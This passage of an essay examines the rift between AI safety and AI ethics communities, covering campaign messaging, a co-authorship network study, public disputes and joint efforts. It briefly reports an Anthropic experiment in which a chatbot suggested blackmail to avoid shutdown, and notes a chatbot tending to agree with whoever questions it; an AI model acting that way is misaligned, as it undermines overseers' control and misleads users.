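Campaigns for the declaration can disclose less than the declaration itself does. *Say No To Reckless AI*, a petition for it run by the campaign group Ekō, includes the clause on superintelligence. But the short statement above the signature box mentions only supporting human dignity, creativity, work and relationships, and holding AI companies accountable. People who read only that statement will sign without learning that they have endorsed a prohibition. Ekō isn't an AI safety group and has no obvious reason to hide the clause. But a petition needs a short summary, and it is easy to leave out the clause most likely to put people off.

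### Safety advocates who want to say "extinction"

Many people in AI safety dislike indirect campaigning as much as its critics do. In 2024 MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, published a communications strategy with the stated objective of persuading the major powers to shut down development of the most advanced AI worldwide. Advisers had told MIRI's staff to be more diplomatic and save their credibility. The staff refused because they thought plenty of other organisations already gave the public a "watered-down version" of what their own staff believed in private, so somebody should say the rest. They also thought that audiences can tell when someone is manipulating them, and that politicians would bargain down any laws a softer message produced until they were too weak to stop a machine that could kill everyone.

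MIRI can't be guilty of co-option, because it doesn't offer bias or chatbots as its reason for campaigning, but it is directly open to the charge of distraction. It is also not completely plain about wanting humanity to build smarter-than-human systems once it knows how to do so safely. MIRI says this in a footnote to its strategy, along with the view that never building them would be tragic. People who join a movement to "shut it down" because they want humans to stay in charge might want that stated in the main text.

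In 2023 the entrepreneur Connor Leahy and a co-author who signs himself Gabe bluntly accused many people in AI safety of lying. They said these people privately think all progress towards artificial general intelligence should stop, but publicly promote milder policies because those seem feasible. On Leahy and Gabe's definition, a person lies if she hides a belief in a way that predictably leaves others with a false one, even if everything she says is true. They also complained that each person who keeps quiet makes it harder for others to speak up, and said people had told them many times that theirs was a minority view within their own field.

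Leahy and Gabe were arguing about pauses rather than chatbots, but their definition would clearly condemn advocates who hide their main worry. It may be too broad. One reply pointed out that a campaigner who wants a minimum wage of $20 can honestly argue for $15 because she thinks it can pass, so long as she doesn't pretend that $15 is all she wants. By that standard, an advocate can honestly campaign for chatbot audits as long as she doesn't suggest that they would satisfy her.

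Another reply to *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* described a case much closer to the charge of co-option. The writer had spoken to a number of people in AI policy and thought many of them feared an AI takeover most but talked to officials about biological weapons, which sound more plausible. The writer did not consider this lying, because these people did think the weapons were a danger, but thought it would become lying if an official asked directly about takeover and they played it down. The writer still found the habit worrying, since officials who might act in time would never hear what their own advisers expected.

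This is one person's impression, and it concerns a danger other than bias or labour. But it comes from an insider, like Krueger's account of how the field adopted the word "safety", and it describes advocates choosing which true claims to make based on what will persuade people.

A point-blank question may not protect an audience, because the audience may still be unable to tell whether the answer is honest. Another commenter recalled a Senate hearing at which the chairman, Gary Peters, asked Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation, about the risk from artificial general intelligence. Matheny said that he didn't know, and recommended outside tests and audits that would be useful whether such a system was near or far. The commenter thought this misrepresented Matheny's beliefs. Someone else in the discussion thought it was a stretch to call "I don't know" a lie, and the answer may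 simply have been true.

*A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* contends that people are ready to hear about the danger from anyone who speaks bluntly, and that the drafters of SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, should have named extinction in it. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, argues that most politicians and members of the public have never heard the case, so groups that worry about seeming respectable are solving the wrong problem. Alfour devised the campaign plan of ControlAI, a British group whose lobbyists ask politicians directly for help against extinction. With three staff, the group persuaded more than a hundred British parliamentarians to back AI safety measures in public. Its openly alarming videos also find viewers when popular presenters make them. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that one had 1.6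 million views, while everything on ControlAI's own channel had about 8,000 over two years.

Events since the Seismic paper have also helped the plain speakers. In November 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues wrote that extinction had never held the public's interest. Ten months later, Coxon's resignation post reached an enormous audience. But viewing a post takes little effort. PauseAI's largest protest, in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people, while a petition against a single data centre in a small Pennsylvania town gathered more than 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. The two sides may both be right, about different audiences, because parliamentarians have staff, time for briefings and a duty to think about remote dangers, unlike people deciding whether to give up a Saturday to protest.

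Advocates who talk openly about extinction can also be inaccurate. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety and doesn't hide his main worry, told other creators how he rescued a video that had flopped. It covered an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it might use blackmail to avoid shutdown. He replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video reached 10 million views.

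Campaigners on both sides of this dispute assume that an advocate has to choose between a message that persuades and one that admits what she fears most. The Seismic test can't show whether they are right, because each of its 18 messages covered a single theme. None described a child's death and then added that the group behind the message also feared something worse. Adding a few such messages to the next round would cost very little and would show how many parents the admission puts off.

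## Has the charge kept the two communities apart?

AI ethics researchers and safety advocates seldom write papers together, and many on the ethics side distrust the other camp. Suspicion of co-option could be one reason, since researchers may not want to work with people they think are only after their reputation. But critics who publicly explain why they keep their distance mostly give other reasons, and the best study of the gap between the two communities doesn't measure trust.

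### From early bridges to open dislike

The first proposals to join the two kinds of work came before the worst of the quarrel. In 2019 Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh of Cambridge argued in Nature Machine Intelligence that near-term and long-term concerns about AI are connected and should not be split. Software that can explain its decisions, for example, would help a patient today and might help people supervise a far more capable machine later. In 2021 Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas suggested that the camps borrow the "incompletely theorized agreement" from legal theory, in which people back the same rule for different reasons. A campaigner against biased lending and someone who fears an AI takeover could both support outside audits without agreeing on which danger is worse.

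Few people took up the offer. In November 2022 Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing expert on leave from his university to work on safety at OpenAI, gave a talk in Austin about his new field. He said that months earlier he had thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" meant roughly the same thing, but had since learned that the two communities "despise each other". Häggström, who quotes the talk, thinks this is exaggerated but truer than one might wish.

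The dislike predated the pause letter, which cited "Stochastic Parrots" and gave the critics their best example of safety advocates misusing ethics research. Aaronson spoke four months before the letter, and Timnit Gebru's attack on effective altruism in *Wired* also appeared in 2022.

The quarrel became more personal in 2023. Lorena O'Neil reports in Rolling Stone India's *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (2023) that when Google pushed Gebru out in December 2020 in a dispute over the "Stochastic Parrots" paper, Gebru noticed that Geoffrey Hinton, then a senior colleague, was silent about it. After Hinton left Google in 2023, Jake Tapper of CNN asked him about this. Hinton answered that Gebru's ideas "aren't as existentially serious" as the idea of machines becoming more intelligent than people and taking over. He later told the magazine that he had never dealt with Gebru at Google,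 and had kept quiet about her dismissal because colleagues he trusted disagreed about it. O'Neil replied that the worsening of racism and sexism is itself "an existential concern".

Rumman Chowdhury, who had spoken up for Gebru and then led Twitter's ethics team until Elon Musk got rid of it, told O'Neil that the fears of the "Doomers" were unsurprising. She said most Doomers are rich, white or male enough to escape structural inequality, so they think the biggest problem in the world is whether AI can set off a nuclear weapon.

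Hinton also gave O'Neil the statement that ranks a takeover above discrimination but calls discrimination urgent too. Häggström accuses Gebru and Émile Torres of maliciously cutting the last 14 words, which contain that concession, when they quoted him in their paper on TESCREAL. The cut was unfair to Hinton, but it also shows that Gebru and Torres were accusing him of dismissing discrimination. A critic who thought he was using discrimination to win sympathy would have kept those words as evidence.

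Häggström found that calls for the other side to be quiet come overwhelmingly from AI ethics, and that safety researchers almost never object to the work ethics researchers do. He had expected both sides to complain equally. He belongs mostly to the safety side himself, so he may hear more politeness than an ethics researcher would. Still, one would expect this asymmetry from the difference in funding, because a community whose funders are growing quickly has little reason to complain that a poorer one is taking its place.

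### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller published the most detailed study of the gap, an analysis of co-authorship, in December 2025. They began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. Four were general AI conferences, five dealt with language processing, and three specialised in ethics or in secure and trustworthy machine learning. They kept papers that contained at least one of 216 keywords, such as "reward hacking" for safety or "disparate impact" for ethics, and used a language model to remove irrelevant ones. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. By their keywords, 2,874 papers were purely about safety, 2,959 were purely about ethics, and only 609 mixed the two.

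They then drew a network of the 4,564 authors who had at least two of these papers, linking any two who had written one together. The main measure was homophily, the share of ties that stay inside a group, which was 83.1% among authors. Of the ties involving a safety researcher, 73.5% were with another safety researcher, and the equivalent figure for ethics researchers was 68.2%.

The overall share of co-authorship ties that stay within a camp can be higher than either camp's own share because a tie between the camps counts against both camps but only once in the total. The three figures are consistent if, out of every 100 ties, about 47 join two safety researchers, 36 join two ethics researchers and 17 join one of each. If the same people had chosen co-authors without regard to camp, roughly half the ties would have stayed within one, so the preference for one's own side is fairly strong.

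The calculation allows for only two groups, though, and 2,328 of the 4,564 regular authors (51%) had matched both safety and ethics keywords across their papers. Roytburg and Miller apparently either assigned these people to a camp or left them out. They nevertheless describe the 83.1% as collaboration between people who work exclusively on one side.

The divide looks weaker when papers are linked instead of people. Two papers are linked if they share an author, and 71.2% of those links connect papers in the same camp. For safety papers the figure is only 46.5%, so more than half of their links lead to ethics papers. Roytburg and Miller attribute this to a small number of prolific authors who publish on both sides. When they removed the 400 best-connected papers, the safety figure rose to 62.0%.

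They regard the ties between the camps as fragile for the same reason. They looked for the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety researcher and each ethics researcher in the network. The best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, were on 58.0% of these chains.

Any field has a few professors with dozens of students and collaborators, so Roytburg and Miller checked how much of the concentration of paths came from the divide. They kept the network as it was and assigned the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random, 1,000 times. The top 1% of authors still carried 52.9% of the paths, compared with 58.0% under the real labels. The difference is statistically significant but small, so most of the concentration comes from the way researchers collaborate generally. Deleting the 100 best-connected authors reduced the top 1%'s share to zero, but it did the same in the randomly labelled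 networks.

The last measure counts the pairs of researchers connected by a short chain of co-authors. If Ana wrote a paper with Ben, and Ben wrote one with Chloe, Ana is two steps from Chloe.

| Steps allowed | Two safety researchers | Two ethics researchers | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

Within five steps, 16.9% of pairs with one researcher from each camp are connected, compared with 21.5% if the camp labels were assigned at random. This supports Roytburg and Miller's view that the camps are further apart than would be expected by chance. But pairs of ethics researchers are connected even less often, at 15.0%. Ethics researchers probably write in smaller teams, which makes the chains between them longer. At seven steps, the extra distance between the camps is no longer statistically significant.

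### Other explanations for the gap

These numbers don't show that perceived co-option caused the separation, because differences in funding, discipline and conferences would produce most of it anyway. A philanthropist who funds work on controlling superintelligence will bring together people who want to work on that. A sociologist of policing and an engineer who makes image classifiers harder to fool would have trouble writing a paper together even if they were on good terms. The two camps also go to different conferences. FAccT and AIES supplied 1,349 of the 6,442 papers, about a fifth.

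Specialists in most fields write mainly with one another. A useful comparison, which Roytburg and Miller didn't make, would be with two branches of AI that have no quarrel, such as machine translation and speech recognition. If 80% of the ties between researchers in those branches also stayed inside one branch, distrust would explain little of the separation between the two communities.

The homophily figure pools all the years from 2020 to 2025, so it doesn't compare the period before the quarrel with the period after it. Someone could use the dates of conference papers to calculate it separately for the years up to the pause letter and the years since. But even a rise after 2023 would be hard to interpret, because ChatGPT drew many new researchers into safety, and newcomers who have never met an ethics researcher would raise the figure even if they resented no one. A better test would follow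 individual ethics researchers whose work safety advocates had cited, and see whether they stopped collaborating with safety researchers sooner than similar colleagues whose work had not been cited.

The study also covers a different group from the one the charge is about. Its safety keywords include "red teaming", "human feedback" and "interpretability", which many engineers use without worrying about extinction. Roytburg and Miller left out preprints, where much of the newest safety work appears. Their network also excludes lobbyists who never publish at conferences, and it misses collaboration between people who campaign together but don't write papers.

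Roytburg and Miller suspect that the barriers are "more social and institutional than they are intellectual". They suppose that the complaints about distraction and vague recommendations explain the separation, but they don't test this. They mention the broad support for the moratorium proposed in 2023 and the founding of DAIR as signs of common ground. The pairing is odd, since DAIR published the best-known statement against the letter that asked for the moratorium.

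### The reasons people give

A survey of people who refused to cooperate would be more informative than a count of their papers, but nobody seems to have done one. The evidence is therefore what they have chosen to say in public.

Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote "Stochastic Parrots", come closest to making the charge of co-option, since they objected to the Future of Life Institute's use of their paper in its open letter. But they criticised the letter mainly for its hype and longtermism, and never accused the institute of pretending to care about present-day harms.

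Torres refuses an alliance even with people who want to stop the AI race. Häggström, summarising a podcast, says this is because Torres believes that safety advocates share the accelerationists' goals and will join the race to superintelligence once they think they have solved alignment. This fear of betrayal resembles the charge of co-option, but Torres expects safety advocates to abandon caution, not the victims of biased software.

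If ethics researchers kept away from safety advocates mainly because they doubted that the advocates cared about workers, they should have been pleased when Bernie Sanders, a senator with a long record on wages, took up the subject. In March 2026 Sanders released a video of himself questioning Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, about privacy. According to Techdirt's *Bernie Sanders “Interviewed” A Chatbot To Expose AI’s Secrets* (2026), more than two million people viewed it, and a chatbot's alarming answers reveal little because it tends to agree with whoever is asking.

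Gebru shared the video with the comment "at this point, Bernie’s job seems to be lobbying for Anthropic". When Sanders's supporters attacked her, she explained on Mastodon that privacy in AI was "a real problem" but that he had fallen for a "corporate psyop" of the kind nobody seems to learn from. Sanders was talking about a present-day harm that she also cares about, not about extinction, and she objected that the way he did it would benefit the company. This is the complaint about company plots, and it would apply equally to a senator who had never heard of existential risk.

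Her view had not softened by November 2026, when she told Duran that men with money write such letters every few years. She mentioned one from the Future of Life Institute in 2015 and called the latest warnings "the same old, same old, basically, with more money".

Emily Bender and Alex Hanna have also criticised Sanders's sources. In October 2025 the Democratic staff of his Senate committee estimated that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs in ten years. In their newsletter, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, Bender and Hanna applauded Sanders's concern for working people but complained that the staff had used ChatGPT for the analysis and had not spoken to workers whose jobs were at risk. They asked him to stop taking cues from "AI Doomers like Hinton" and others with interests in the industry. Hinton had left the industry by then, so describing him as having an interest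 in it fits him badly.

In December 2025 Sanders became the first member of Congress to demand a moratorium on new data centres, and in March he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill for one. Marx (2026), in *Bernie and AOC Are Taking On AI*, argues that only Ocasio-Cortez is doing this properly, because Sanders responds to the industry's stories while she talks to experts who understand the technology. Since both sponsor the same bill, the objection is to the people Sanders listens to and has little to do with his goals or sincerity.

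The journalist Brian Merchant, who writes about workers and automation, reports a similar reaction. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* quotes him as saying that Sanders's remarks on existential risk were "alienating among certain people on the labor left". He adds that many in the labour movement see AI as the latest form of automation and surveillance. People who hold that view find warnings about superintelligence implausible, and they may think such warnings flatter AI companies.

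One of the clearest first-person refusals comes from the safety side. On 28 February 2026 the campaign group Pause AI held a British protest jointly with Pull the Plug, a left-leaning group. Phil Hazelden, a programmer who thinks AI could end humanity, attended and disliked most of the speeches. He wrote that the mood was a general left-wing hostility to big technology companies, "which is not something I want to lend weight to". He supports alliances between groups that disagree deeply, but felt that the other group wasn't cooperating with him. His complaint is almost the reverse of the co-option charge, because he came to protest against extinction and felt that he was adding to the numbers for somebody else's cause.

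These accounts can't rule out co-option as a hidden reason. People seldom publish their reasons for declining an invitation, and a researcher who suspects that a safety group wants to use her name may not answer the email. Someone who complains of "hype" may also partly mean that she feels used. But the critics have been blunt about their other objections, and they have no obvious reason to hold back this one.

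### Joint work since 2023

Some ethics researchers have worked with safety researchers despite the quarrel. After the Bletchley summit, governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chaired and which appeared in January 2025. Its many contributors include Hinton and Stuart Russell, as well as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who had called the pause letter misleading, and Alondra Nelson, who signed the FAccT conference's rival statement. Deborah Raji, known for auditing commercial facial recognition, and Emma Strubell, who measured how much energy it takes to train language models, also contributed.

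People who contribute to a report don't necessarily endorse every line of it, and a panel that governments assemble is weaker evidence of friendship between the two communities than one that researchers form themselves. Roytburg and Miller complain that the report concentrates on technical control and existential risk and largely neglects bias. That is somewhat harsh, because the report has a section on bias. They make the opposite complaint about UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, which offers guidance on fairness but doesn't deal with catastrophe.

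The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI was an attempt to build something more permanent. It held its first conference in Paris in February 2025, and Roytburg and Miller addressed their paper to its members. They praise the association for including both safety and ethics in its name, but point out that its call for papers still puts them in separate tracks. They want joint tracks that require technical and social scientists to write together, with reviewers from both fields. They also want shared tests that check, at the same time, whether a model resists attempts to bypass its safeguards and whether it treats different groups fairly.

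Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI Aren't Binary*, call the split a "false binary" between overlapping communities and worry that describing it as a war will produce one. The 2,328 authors in Roytburg and Miller's network who had used both vocabularies are good evidence for this view. Another example of the overlap is Narayanan, who helped write the 2023 attack on the extinction statement, contributed to Bengio's report and has changed his mind about distraction.

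Campaigners have formed broader alliances than scholars, though mostly with groups outside the two communities. The Pro-Human AI Declaration of 2026 brought safety groups together with teachers, actors and parents. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA had already endorsed SB 1047, California's failed bill on catastrophic risk, in 2024. These allies can bring more votes than a university department, so safety advocates may not feel much need to make peace with Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their co-authors on "Stochastic Parrots".

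The alliances are also less stable than the signatures suggest. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that political funds backed by Meta, OpenAI and technology figures close to Donald Trump attack the safety community as "doomers", giving it a common opponent with the left. Yet in a Democratic primary in North Carolina, a fund led by the safety advocate Brad Carson backed Valerie Foushee, while Sanders endorsed her challenger, Nida Allam, who narrowly lost. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem*, published soon after Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez introduced their bill, says popular anger at AI is "not quite working out" as safety people had hoped.

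Concern about extinction has since gained support on the left. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that in September the senator openly sided with people who fear an apocalypse, and it includes the familiar reply that such talk is another form of hype. Two weeks later Leigh Phillips, in Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026), urged the left to stop dismissing the danger and to use both unions and state regulation against it. The same magazine had recently published Richard Seymour's argument that warnings of doom are a sales pitch. Socialists now disagree among themselves about the risk of extinction, much as AI researchers do.

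The most surprising combination is a lawsuit that Public Citizen, the consumer group Ralph Nader founded in 1971, and other nonprofits filed in San Francisco on 12 November 2026 against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. According to Claims Journal, the plaintiffs want the court to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings from the companies' own leaders that the technology could threaten humanity.

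Here a group from outside AI safety has borrowed the extinction argument, which reverses the usual charge. The borrowing is hard to criticise because the plaintiffs are quoting the defendants' own words against them and asking for a remedy that addresses the danger they cite. Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Narayanan took the executives at their word in much the same way when they criticised the extinction statement in 2023, but Public Citizen is asking a judge to do so.

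People who doubt the danger can also support the suit. A consumer lawyer could regard superintelligence as a fantasy and still think it unfair for a company to sell a product that its own chief executive calls a threat to humanity. The suit was weeks old in early December, and no court had yet decided whether unfair-competition law can support such an order. The suit is suggestive but limited evidence about the two communities, because Public Citizen is a consumer group and AI ethics scholars did not lead the case.

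### Reasons to stay apart

Most people who write about the split want to close it. Häggström ends his essay by calling on both sides to unite, and suggests that safety advocates could help by talking less about distant future generations and more about people who might die within years. But ethics researchers could have good reasons to refuse to unite even if they believed every safety advocate was sincere.

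The best reason for keeping the two communities apart is independence. Gebru's departure from Google shows what can happen when a critic depends on the organisation she studies. Google told its employees to take their names off the "Stochastic Parrots" paper. Gebru asked who had reviewed it and called for a more open process, and within days she no longer worked there. Google maintained that she had resigned. A joint institute for safety and ethics would probably get most of its money from safety funders, because they have most of the money, and some of them have close ties to AI companies. Researchers there might never be ordered to withdraw a paper, but they would know who was funding their next one.

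Joint statements create another difficulty, because a signature supports every clause. Suppose 20 well-known bias researchers and 20 safety advocates sign a text with five demands. Four concern audits, liability, recourse and the pay of data labellers, and the fifth is for a ban on superintelligence. A newspaper will probably lead with the ban. Readers will then think that 40 experts fear extinction, though 20 of them signed for the other four demands and regard the fifth as harmless. The bias researchers would have lent their reputations to a claim they doubt. The pause letter used "Stochastic Parrots" in much the same way by citing it, but without the researchers' agreement.

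Co-option can happen in the other direction too. Ekō's petition for the Pro-Human AI Declaration played down the ban, so safety groups' names ended up supporting a general appeal to human dignity. Hazelden felt something similar in the crowd. Which side gains depends on who summarizes the text, and neither side can control that once it is public.

A merger might also do little for data labellers, whom both fields neglect. Even a conference track split equally between the two fields would include almost nobody who works on labellers' pay. And a shared institution can drop the weaker field's concerns when the politics change, as Britain's AI Security Institute did with bias, and an ethics group with its own staff and donors is harder to shut out.

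The separation also harms the science. People are more likely to check a claim carefully when it comes from a rival, and the public benefits from having two independent groups of experts. But this requires the experts to read each other's work, and most of them don't.

These objections are strongest against shared funding and shared signatures, and much weaker against the kind of agreement Stix and Maas proposed, in which each group backs the same measure in its own words and for its own reasons. When the Center for AI Safety endorsed the AI Now Institute's proposals on liability in 2023, AI Now did not have to sign anything, accept a grant or mention extinction.
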